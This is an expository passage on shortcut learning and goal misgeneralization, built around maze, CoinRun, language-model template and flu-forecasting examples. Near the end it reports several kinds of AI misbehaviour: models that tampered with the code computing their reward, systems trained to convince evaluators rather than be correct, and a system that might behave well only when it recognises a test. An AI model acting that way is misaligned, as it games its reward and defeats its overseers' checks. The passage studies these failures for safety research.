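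Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the model could do well without it. The right test depends on the expected deployment. If a cue will be missing, as color is from a black-and-white camera's images, researchers can test the model by removing that cue. If the cue will be present but point the wrong way, like the mouse's corner, they need to test the model with that cue in conflict with others.

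To find which cue a language model relies on, one can change a question's form and keep its substance. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. Some data-extraction tasks in the training data had a distinctive layout and asked for short answers. The researchers put 1,500 reasoning questions into that layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The layout hardly affected another model, Qwen2-7B, which suggests that the layout hadn't made the questions harder and that Tülu 3 had learned to treat it as a cue for short answers.

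Murray and colleagues also tested where a cue came from. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 sometimes denied that he had. Its training data included about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers rejecting the premise. Asking when someone invented something had become a cue for saying no. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about true inventions, and the false denials became less common. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is stronger evidence than a conflict test alone, because changing the suspected cause in the data changed the behavior.

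Moving the cheese away from the corner shows whether the mouse follows the cheese, but not what it follows if it doesn't. The designer can mirror the walls so that the corner's shape appears on the other side. A mouse that responds to the shape will go there, while one that responds to position or has a habit of heading up and to the right will go to the usual corner. Placing the old maze inside a larger one can then separate position from habit, because the mouse can now go farther up and to the right than the old corner. In each test, the designer should also record how often the mouse reaches none of these places, because a ratio of corner visits to cheese visits leaves out the runs in which the mouse gets lost.

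## Calculating what a change of environment costs

Setting the cues in conflict shows which one a model follows. How much this matters depends on how often that cue fails in deployment, how it fails, and how much harm the errors do. With rough estimates of all three, a designer can calculate whether a model that follows a shortcut will do worse than one that follows the core cue.

### Four ways a cue can fail

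The soccer cue for city size can illustrate all four.

- It stops predicting. If the league gave out its places by lottery, the city with a team would be the larger one only half the time.
- It reverses. If the league reserved its places for small towns, the city with a team would usually be the smaller one.
- It stops discriminating. If every city had a team, the cue wouldn't favor either city in any pair.
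- It separates from a cue it used to accompany. Suppose that cities with a team are usually also on the Intercity line. If the railway moved the line, the two cues would favor different cities more often.

Separation is easy to overlook because each cue can stay as valid as before. Suppose three cues are each right 90% of the time, and in training they are always wrong on the same cases. Following the majority is then no more accurate than following one cue. If their errors become independent in deployment, following one cue is still right 90% of the time, but following the majority is right 97% of the time. The regret of a policy that follows one cue, meaning the gap between its accuracy and that of the best possible policy, has grown from zero to seven percentage points. In the mouse example, separation also destroyed the cue's validity.

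Designers can measure a cue's discrimination rate and its agreement with other cues from the deployment inputs alone. They normally need the right answers for at least a sample of cases to find out whether a cue has stopped predicting or has reversed.

### The break-even share

Suppose a model chooses between two options. In training, the shortcut cue is right in 95% of cases and the core cue in 90%. In a share s of deployment cases, the shortcut becomes uninformative and is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is then

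0.95(1 − s) + 0.50s = 0.95 − 0.45s

The core cue's accuracy stays at 0.90, while the shortcut's falls from 0.95 to 0.50 in a share s of cases. The core cue is therefore more accurate overall once s exceeds 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. If the shortcut instead reverses in those cases and is right in only 5% of them, its overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.90s, and the core cue is more accurate once s exceeds about 6%.

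| Share of cases affected | Shortcut, if uninformative there | Shortcut, if reversed there | Core cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 86% | 90% |
| 20% | 86% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 50% | 90% |

In general, if a is the shortcut's lead in ordinary cases and b is the core cue's lead in the affected ones,

break-even share = a / (a + b)

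The shift may also make the core cue less accurate. If the core cue's accuracy falls to 70% in the cases where the shortcut is uninformative, b is only 0.20 and the break-even share rises to 20%.

The number of options also matters. A useless cue is right half the time when there are two options, but only 1% of the time when there are a hundred squares to choose from, and the break-even share then falls to about 5%. With two options, a reversed cue is better than a useless one for anyone who notices the reversal, because they can do the opposite of what it suggests and be right 95% of the time. A policy that can't change doesn't benefit from this.

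A designer who doesn't know s can use the rate at which the two cues disagree instead. If the cues' errors are independent and the core cue is still right 90% of the time, a shortcut with accuracy A disagrees with it in 0.9 − 0.8A of cases. The cues disagree in 14% of cases in training, and in 18% once the shortcut's accuracy has fallen to 90%, whether the shortcut became useless in some cases or reversed in fewer. More than 18% disagreement in deployment therefore means that the core cue is now more accurate. The designer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, but needs a way to read off both cues and confidence that the core cue's accuracy hasn't fallen.

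These figures are for models that use only one cue. A real network may combine cues, but the same formula works if the designer replaces the validities with the network's measured accuracy on ordinary and affected cases.

### When some errors cost more

Errors in unusual situations can be worse than ordinary ones. If an error in an affected case costs k times as much as an error elsewhere, the break-even share becomes

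a / (a + kb)

With a reversed shortcut and k = 10, it falls from 6% to about 0.6%. Suppose the shortcut reverses in 1% of 100,000 decisions:

| | Shortcut | Core cue |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 99,000 ordinary cases | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Errors in the 1,000 affected cases | 950 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 90% |
| Total cost, with k = 10 | 14,450 | 10,900 |

The shortcut is four points more accurate and costs a third more. A designer who compared only accuracies would choose the wrong model.

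An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed over time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole deployment environment reverses the shortcut, and otherwise nothing changes. The shortcut's expected accuracy is 90.5%, slightly better than the core cue's. But if the reversal happens, the model will be wrong 95% of the time, which is very different from making a few more mistakes every day. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how quickly somebody would notice and switch the model off.

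### Kind and wicked settings

These calculations depend on how closely two settings match. The psychologists Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer distinguish the setting in which a person acquires information for an inference from the setting in which the person applies it. They call learning "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they don't. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) recommends that engineers use this distinction to think about the systems they build.

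For a trained model, the two settings are the training and deployment environments. The same training can be kind for one deployment and wicked for another. The mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the corner, which was kind preparation for more mazes like those but wicked preparation for mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even though the reward was correct every time.

Feedback can also mislead a learner when the learner's own actions produce it. Hogarth's best example, which he took from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor whose hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid kept coming true. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. His hunches were a highly valid cue in his ward, but they would have lost that validity as soon as he started washing his hands.

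Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tell this story while working out when to trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They agreed on two conditions:

1. The environment must contain sufficiently valid cues.
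2. The person must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

Nurses who can tell that a newborn is developing an infection before the blood test shows it meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, since the price of a stock already reflects any useful public information. The cues can be imperfect. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because skilled players find better bets, even though they lose many of them.

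Kahneman and Klein advise judging a person's intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it. Confidence is not one of the conditions. They write that it often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so people can be very sure of a judgment based on weak, redundant evidence.

The mouse seems to meet both conditions, because its mazes had perfectly valid cues and it had plenty of practice. But the conditions have to hold for each kind of situation, and the mouse had practiced in only one kind of maze. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" because professionals are typically skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and experienced firefighters may misjudge a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage.

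They also consider recognizing an unfamiliar situation a mark of real expertise. A model that could do this reliably might stop or ask for help when the cheese was missing from the corner. The mouse could not do either, and training gave it no incentive to learn how.

### Rules that outlive their environment

People often keep using a strategy after it has stopped working well. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer studied this with a game in which participants bought information about invented companies and then picked the better stock. In some versions of the game, additional cues were worth their price, while in others participants earned more by deciding on the first good cue. New players mostly found the strategy that suited their version. When the researchers then changed the payoffs, most participants kept their old strategy. Telling them that something had changed helped only a little,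 as did giving them a similar but different task. Strategies that weighed all the cues were somewhat harder to give up than take-the-best.

Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, explains this inertia with a theory of how people learn which strategy to use. Each strategy has a running total, which starts at some initial value and grows by whatever the strategy earns. The chance that a person uses strategy i is its share of all the totals:

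p(i) = q(i) / (q(1) + q(2) + … + q(n))

Suppose a person has two strategies that each start with 9 points and gain one point for each correct decision. (In a similar stock game, Rieskamp estimated that participants started with an average of 18 points in total.) After 100 correct decisions with the first strategy, the totals are 109 and 9, so the person will try the second only about 8% of the time. The second strategy would need 100 successes to catch up, and more if the first still worked occasionally. This theory predicts that people will take longer to abandon a strategy that has worked well for them.

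Evidence from another learned rule, the risk–reward heuristic, is more mixed. People who don't know the odds of a gamble can estimate them from the size of the prize, because in many real gambles large prizes are unlikely. A one-dollar roulette bet on a single number wins $35 with a chance of 1 in 38, and a bet on red wins $1 with a chance of 18 in 38. *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (Pleskac and Hertwig, 2014) found the same pattern in 34,443 bets on British horse races, in life insurance and, less strongly, in farmers' choices of bull semen. *The Heuristic Mind*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, attributes the pattern to competition, because large rewards attract more competitors, which lowers each one's chance. The theory also predicts that the link between prize and odds weakens when a system is out of equilibrium, as a new market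 may be.

Leuker, Pachur and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting risk–reward structures in decision making under uncertainty*, tested whether people keep using the heuristic in an environment where it doesn't hold. In the first experiment, one group chose between gambles whose prizes and probabilities were unrelated overall. Afterwards, they still estimated that larger prizes were less likely. They could have learned this in the laboratory rather than from everyday experience, because the larger prize in each pair of gambles had the lower probability. In the second experiment, people saw one gamble at a time, and the effect disappeared. A group that saw gambles in which large prizes were likely learned the opposite rule. In the third experiment, people learned a relation between prizes and probabilities from bets on the weather in Berlin, but didn't apply it to bets on the weather in Dushanbe.

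People don't always carry a rule into the wrong environment. They kept strategies that had been earning them money, but they gave up an everyday expectation fairly easily when new gambles contradicted it. The analogy between these people and a trained model probably makes the model seem more adaptable than it is. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training can't revise its rule while in use, unless training has also taught it to adjust to recent observations.

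### Last week's flu figures

Google Flu Trends, which ran until 2015, used Google searches to estimate how many American doctor visits were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables out of 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

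*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares Google's model with a recency heuristic that uses a single number. The heuristic predicts that the share of visits that are flu-related this week will equal the latest weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The table shows the average error from March 2007 to August 2015.

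| Prediction for this week | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The figure from a year earlier | 0.73 |

The comparison slightly favors the heuristic, because the CDC revises its figures and the 0.20 is based on the final ones. With the figures as first published, and excluding weeks that lacked them, the heuristic's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42.

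Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that Google's model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it was poorly suited to predicting a summer outbreak. People also searched for flu because it was in the news, which made searches a less reliable sign of illness. The heuristic used last week's figure, which had neither problem. The successful methods all used a recent measurement of what they were predicting. Katsikopoulos and colleagues see the result as support for simple rules in unstable environments, but using the figure from a year earlier is just as simple and did worst of all. A regression with two adjustable numbers did about as well as the heuristic when it used the same recent figure.

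Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the key property is adaptability, which both simple and complex models can have. Suppose that weekly figures vary randomly around a mean, and that the mean suddenly moves by D. A rule that always predicts the old mean will be off by about D every week after that. The recency rule will be off by about D once, and then its predictions will center on the new mean. However, it predicts last week's figure, which contains its own random error, and this doubles the variance of the prediction error.

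Whether that price is worth paying depends on the size of the shift and how long it lasts. Take 100 weeks in which the noise has a variance of 1 and the mean moves after week 90. The total expected squared errors are

fixed mean: 100 + 10D²

recency: 200 + D²

If D is 2, the totals are 140 and 204, and the fixed rule is better. If D is 4, they are 260 and 216, and the recency rule is better. In a stable environment the recency rule is always worse.

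It also fails when change is continuous and fast. If cases double every week, last week's figure is always half of this week's, and Castle warns against relying on it in such an epidemic. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a version that adds the latest week's change to the latest figure. With weekly doubling, this version would still be 25% too low. On the flu data, it reduced the average error only slightly.

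A simple rule can therefore survive a shift in two ways. It can use a cue whose link to the right answer doesn't depend on what changed, as the look of the cheese doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Or it can keep using new information about the right answer, as the recency rule does. "Go to the corner" does neither. Under the recency rule, a mouse that went wherever the cheese last was would miss once if the cheese moved to another corner and stayed there. If the cheese appeared on a random one of a hundred squares each time, the mouse would be right about 1% of the time, because the last location wouldn't help predict the next one. After each miss, the mouse would also need to find out where the cheese had been, and in deployment there is often nobody to tell it.

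Google's test with the 0.97 correlation shows how a shift can go unnoticed. A constant error doesn't lower a correlation, so predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with results of 12, 13, 14 and 15. More importantly, the test year still resembled the training years. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish out-of-sample testing, which uses new cases from the same population as the training data, from out-of-population testing, which uses cases from a different one. Machine learning researchers routinely test out of sample, but only out-of-population testing can show how much accuracy a model will lose after a shift.

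### Sentence templates in language models

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran an out-of-population test to see whether language models use the grammatical form of a question as a cue to its subject. They define a template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography usually share one template, a model can learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees that template, whatever the words mean.

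The researchers built about 21,600 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the pair Paris and France. Each type of fact, or domain, had its own template, so sentences about countries always had one form and sentences about artistic genres always had another. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, then tested each fact in its own template and in templates from other domains. In other tests, they replaced words with antonyms or with random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the sentence in a different form. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first within the domain and then across domains.

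| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

This is a case of separation. The link between Paris and France still held, but the template no longer appeared with the domain it had always accompanied. Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points. The antonyms are the clearest sign that the models relied little on meaning, since reversing a sentence's meaning barely changed their answers as long as the template was familiar. But the templates weren't the only cue, because the models did badly when random words filled them.

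Larger models handled paraphrases within a domain better, but they depended on the template at least as much. The largest model's performance dropped the most when a fact appeared in another domain's original wording. No training example paired a fact with another domain's template, so training never penalized the models for relying on the template.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the wording was so neutral that the template was also the main indication of which fact about Paris the model should supply. A person trained on these sentences might have hesitated too. The researchers also made template and domain correlate perfectly, which they rarely do in ordinary data. In tests with existing datasets, the results varied by model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 61% within the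 domain to 46% across domains, while the score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%.

We can put the figures from the first experiment into the break-even formula. If a fifth of the facts in deployment came in another domain's template, all three OLMo models would get about 83% right, despite their different sizes. A model that ignored templates and got 90% right everywhere would score lower than the largest OLMo model on a standard test, but would do better in deployment if more than about 7% of the facts came in another domain's template.

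## Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

A drop in accuracy shows that a cue has failed, but not what the model does instead. A mouse in a maze may get stuck among unfamiliar walls, which suggests it has lost the ability to navigate, or it may go efficiently to an empty corner, which suggests it has learned the wrong goal.

The two failures need different remedies, because training that would help the stuck mouse would only get the other mouse to its corner sooner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world should make the policy more competent in new places, but if its estimate of what is rewarding is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong goal.

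### Two definitions

The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues had called the problem "objective robustness failure" and adopted the new term in the 2022 version of their paper. They define it as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

To make "act capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. Either it is pursuing some goal, or it is what they call a device, which reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule such as "turn left at a wall". The probability of the path under the goal explanation is

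P(path | agent) = sum over all goals of P(goal) × P(path | goal)

and the calculation for devices is the same, with rules in place of goals. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation.

The researchers tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. For paths that led straight to the correct target or to its former location, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost ability in a small world, but in a large one the calculation becomes intractable and it is hard to decide which candidate goals to include.

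Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without the probabilities. A model misgeneralizes if it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. A capability is, roughly, anything people could get the system to do with a little tuning. In their toy example, a program learns from two of Alice's past bookings how much weight to give to a flight's price, its stops and whether it is at night. Alice likes cheap daytime flights, but weights that favor expensive night flights fit both bookings too. If the program learns those weights, it later books the worst flight on the list. Anyone could make it pick the cheapest flight by changing the weights, so it has the capability.

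The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might fail to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place and competently go somewhere else, which they count as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this counts only if a little tuning could get the agent to go to the coin.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

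The varied training levels had taught the agent to handle new obstacles but provided no evidence about the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end. One reader of an early version of the graph, published in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), took it to show a reduction to about a third. The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position became more random. The researchers had counted those runs separately, whereas a single score would have mixed them with the drop in missed coins.

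An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues calculated how many coins an agent would miss if it couldn't see them. Their original agent missed slightly fewer, so it may have responded to the coin a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests it was collecting coins by accident. When they trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

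"Go to the end" could still mean either "move right" or "go to the wall", since every level ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. That favors "move right". But the network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it, so the two parts of the network had learned different proxies.

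### Keys, trees and a misleading partner

In another of their games, the agent earns points only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys may have been easier to learn to pursue because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

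The researchers described the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The reader of the early version suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which fits much of the same behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later modeled the proxy as a reward for both keys and chests. In levels with many chests, an agent following that proxy would pick up keys somewhat earlier than is best, so the training levels contained some evidence against it, unlike the original CoinRun levels.

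Two goals can also call for the same behavior until an agent becomes more skilled. Shah and colleagues continuously trained an agent on a small grid with ten trees. It earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible" both called for getting better at cutting. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut more slowly. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, the agent never recovered.

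*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit five marked places in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it left. Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong place next. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe its penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. Presumably training had never given it a reason to abandon a partner.

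A score that far below chance is hard to explain by lost ability. Someone guessing on 20 true-or-false questions will get them all wrong about once in a million attempts, so a person who gets them all wrong almost certainly knows something about the answers. The agent likewise needed its navigation skills to visit the wrong places so reliably. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view of the world instead, the result was an ordinary capability failure.

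The language model Gopher output "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. Its ten examples make this mistake look more reasonable than it was, because its prompt also said that the computer gives the answer once it knows the values of all the variables. Shah and colleagues tested 100 prompts for each number of unknowns. With unknowns present, the model could still identify which values it needed, but its arithmetic was less reliable and it got some sums wrong.

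When later asked how much coaxing these examples had taken, Shah recalled that the anti-expert case had needed none and the Gopher idea had worked immediately. Another experiment needed a lot of adjustment. His team wanted an agent that had learned to collect shields against monsters to keep collecting them after the monsters were gone. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. In one, the team expected a language model that had learned to summarize news to invent facts when summarizing essays. It sometimes did, but on the whole it behaved oddly and didn't competently pursue a wrong goal.

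The published cases were therefore selected because they worked. They show that goal misgeneralization happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Shortcuts and flawed rewards

All these agents relied on a shortcut cue, but a model can do that without pursuing a wrong goal in any useful sense. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a model learns a shortcut policy in ordinary shortcut learning and a shortcut reward function in goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues count more cases as goal misgeneralization. For example, they say that one can interpret a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photos as having the goal of detecting rulers.

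Saying that a classifier has a goal adds little, because "its goal is to detect rulers" and "it uses rulers as a cue" predict the same answers. For the mouse, "its goal is the corner" predicts more than a list of cues would, such as that the mouse will take a detour if someone blocks its usual path. That seems a good reason to keep the word "goal" for systems that act over many steps and can adjust to obstacles.

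A recent case falls between a wrong goal and a lost ability. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent on factual questions, which it could typically solve by searching the web, and on math questions, which required running code. The factual questions also came with answer tags. When the researchers added these tags to a math question, the agent searched the web. This shows that the tags influenced its choice of tool as a shortcut cue. To call this a wrong goal, one would also want to see the agent persist, for instance by rewording its searches when they turned up nothing.

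A flawed reward can lead to behavior that resembles goal misgeneralization but has a different cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Those systems did what the feedback favored. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to an incorrect specification, and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one.

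Langosco and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from bad generalization by applying the training reward to the unwanted behavior. If the behavior scores high, the reward was flawed. If it scores low, as running past the coin does, the reward was right and the model generalized badly.

This works only if we know what the reward would have been. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had mostly seen harmless questions in training, where "give an informative answer" was always right. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice to a refusal. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy. Without knowing how the raters would have scored a refusal, we can't tell whether the model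 learned the wrong goal or did what the ratings would have rewarded.

A flawed reward and goal misgeneralization can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which training rewarded models for minor faults, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models then occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward. The reward was flawed in the training tasks, and the models generalized what they learned there to much worse behavior.

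### Three measurements

The founding experiments suggest a test that a designer can apply to any model with a suspected proxy goal:

1. Find new situations in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior, and measure how well the model does by the intended goal.
2. On the same runs, measure how well it does by the proxy.
3. Change those situations as little as possible so that the two goals agree, and measure again.

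For the mouse, the last step is to put the cheese back in the corner of the same mazes and check whether the mouse can still get around their walls. Using the old training mazes instead wouldn't show whether the moved cheese or the new walls caused the failure.

Here are some invented results for 100 mazes:

| Cheese moved: gets the cheese | Cheese moved: reaches the corner | Cheese back in the corner: gets it | Likely explanation |
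|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 96 | The mouse pursues the cheese |
| 20 | 95 | 96 | It pursues the corner |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | It has lost its ability to navigate |
| 20 | 15 | 96 | It pursues something else, or is competent only when the cues agree |
| 60 | 40 | 96 | It pursues different things in different mazes |

If the first two numbers are both high, the mazes probably don't distinguish between the goals, perhaps because the cheese is usually on the way to the corner.

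Each number needs a baseline. The mouse may have reached all 20 pieces of cheese in the second row by accident, and the designer can check by making the cheese invisible and counting how often the mouse crosses its square. A stuck mouse scores perfectly on the proxy "stay where you are", so a high proxy score is evidence of a goal only if an unskilled policy would score much lower. Writing down the proxy before looking at the runs also helps, because afterwards one can find a goal that fits almost any behavior.

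Shaib and colleagues' accuracy figures for sentence templates, across domains and within them, provide the first and third measurements. The second would be the share of wrong answers that were the kind usually paired with the template. If most were, the models were competently following the template, but if the wrong answers had no pattern, the models could not handle the unfamiliar combination.

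### Whether a network has a goal

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these networks learn. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. One can always add another condition that the behavior seen so far doesn't test. Some goals also fit any behavior. If every path ends in a black hole, a mouse that moves at random does as well as possible at reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

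The maze network supports part of this objection. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it. A planner with the cheese as its goal would go by the number of steps, so going to the cheese because it looks close is more like a habit set off by a cue.

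But the network contained more than fixed habits. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 groups of internal values at one stage of the network tracked where the cheese was. By changing a single value out of 32,768, they could often make the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to a place they chose, though this didn't work for every place in the maze. So part of the network worked like a movable target.

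The reply to the objection is that both definitions concern behavior. jbkjr and Langosco use "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had aims because this helps predict what it will do. In that sense, "go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise to the corner" is an acceptable description, and a better one than "go to the corner" because it predicts more. The agent that followed the anti-expert was penalized whether or not anything inside it should be called a goal.

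This reply also makes Rajcic and Søgaard's regress manageable, because a designer only has to separate goals that would lead to different results in deployment. For example, whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese matters only if the mouse will meet more than one piece.

The reply is weaker for more capable systems, which may have a more complicated mix of motivations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behavior is useful to it. Such a system could pass all three measurements if it recognized them as a test. The mouse can't recognize a test, so its behavior is enough to tell a wrong goal from a lost ability.

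### What perfect training scores leave open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that an agent can be optimal in every training environment and still misgeneralize. Call the intended goal U and the proxy V. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. In every training environment, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for V.
2. In some other environment, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly by U.
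3. Training may produce any agent that is optimal for U in all the training environments.

An agent that is optimal for V everywhere is also optimal for U throughout training (first assumption), so its regret there is zero. Training may produce such an agent (third assumption). Somewhere outside training, it does very badly by U (second assumption), but it still acts competently because it remains optimal for V.

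The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, and the third is the most debatable. Real training favors some of the solutions that fit over others, since networks tend to rely on the cues that are easiest to extract. This tendency may favor either the intended goal or the proxy, and the proof doesn't give a probability for either. It shows that correct rewards and perfect training scores aren't enough to rule out the proxy. To rule it out, a designer also has to add situations in which the goals differ, or know something about which solutions the training method favors.

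Friedl and colleagues focus mainly on honesty. Suppose an engineer rewards an AI system for judging correctly whether pieces of code work. If the engineer's own judgments are right throughout training but would be wrong about code with subtle errors, the reward is correct but ambiguous. The system earns the same reward for saying what is true as for saying what the engineer would believe, and training may produce either behavior. If the engineer already makes predictable mistakes in training, the reward itself is flawed, and an agent capable enough to maximize it will repeat those mistakes.

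The first assumption is strict. The original CoinRun levels come close to meeting it, but a single level with the coin in the middle would violate it. The game with keys and chests doesn't meet it, because a policy that values keys for themselves picks them up too early even in training. The agent still misgeneralized in that game, so a little evidence against the proxy doesn't always prevent misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a theorem that covers training in which situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy occur but are rare.

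## Counting the training situations that separate the goals

Friedl and colleagues' proof applies when the intended goal and the proxy always require the same behavior during training. Real training usually includes a few situations where they require different behavior, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare these situations can be before a policy that pursues the proxy may count as good enough in training. They also tested whether searching for them during training helps.

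### A policy that training can accept

Suppose that a policy's score by the intended goal always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem uses four numbers:

- α (alpha) is the share of training situations that are distinguishing.
- β (beta) is the share of deployment situations that are distinguishing.
- C is the size of the loss. In every distinguishing situation, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly scores more than C below the best possible score.
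- ε (epsilon) is the slack that training leaves, meaning how far a policy's average training score can be below the best possible average when training stops.

In all other situations, any policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also gets the best possible score.

If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that training can accept, that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and that loses more than βC there. To prove this, we can build the policy and add up its losses:

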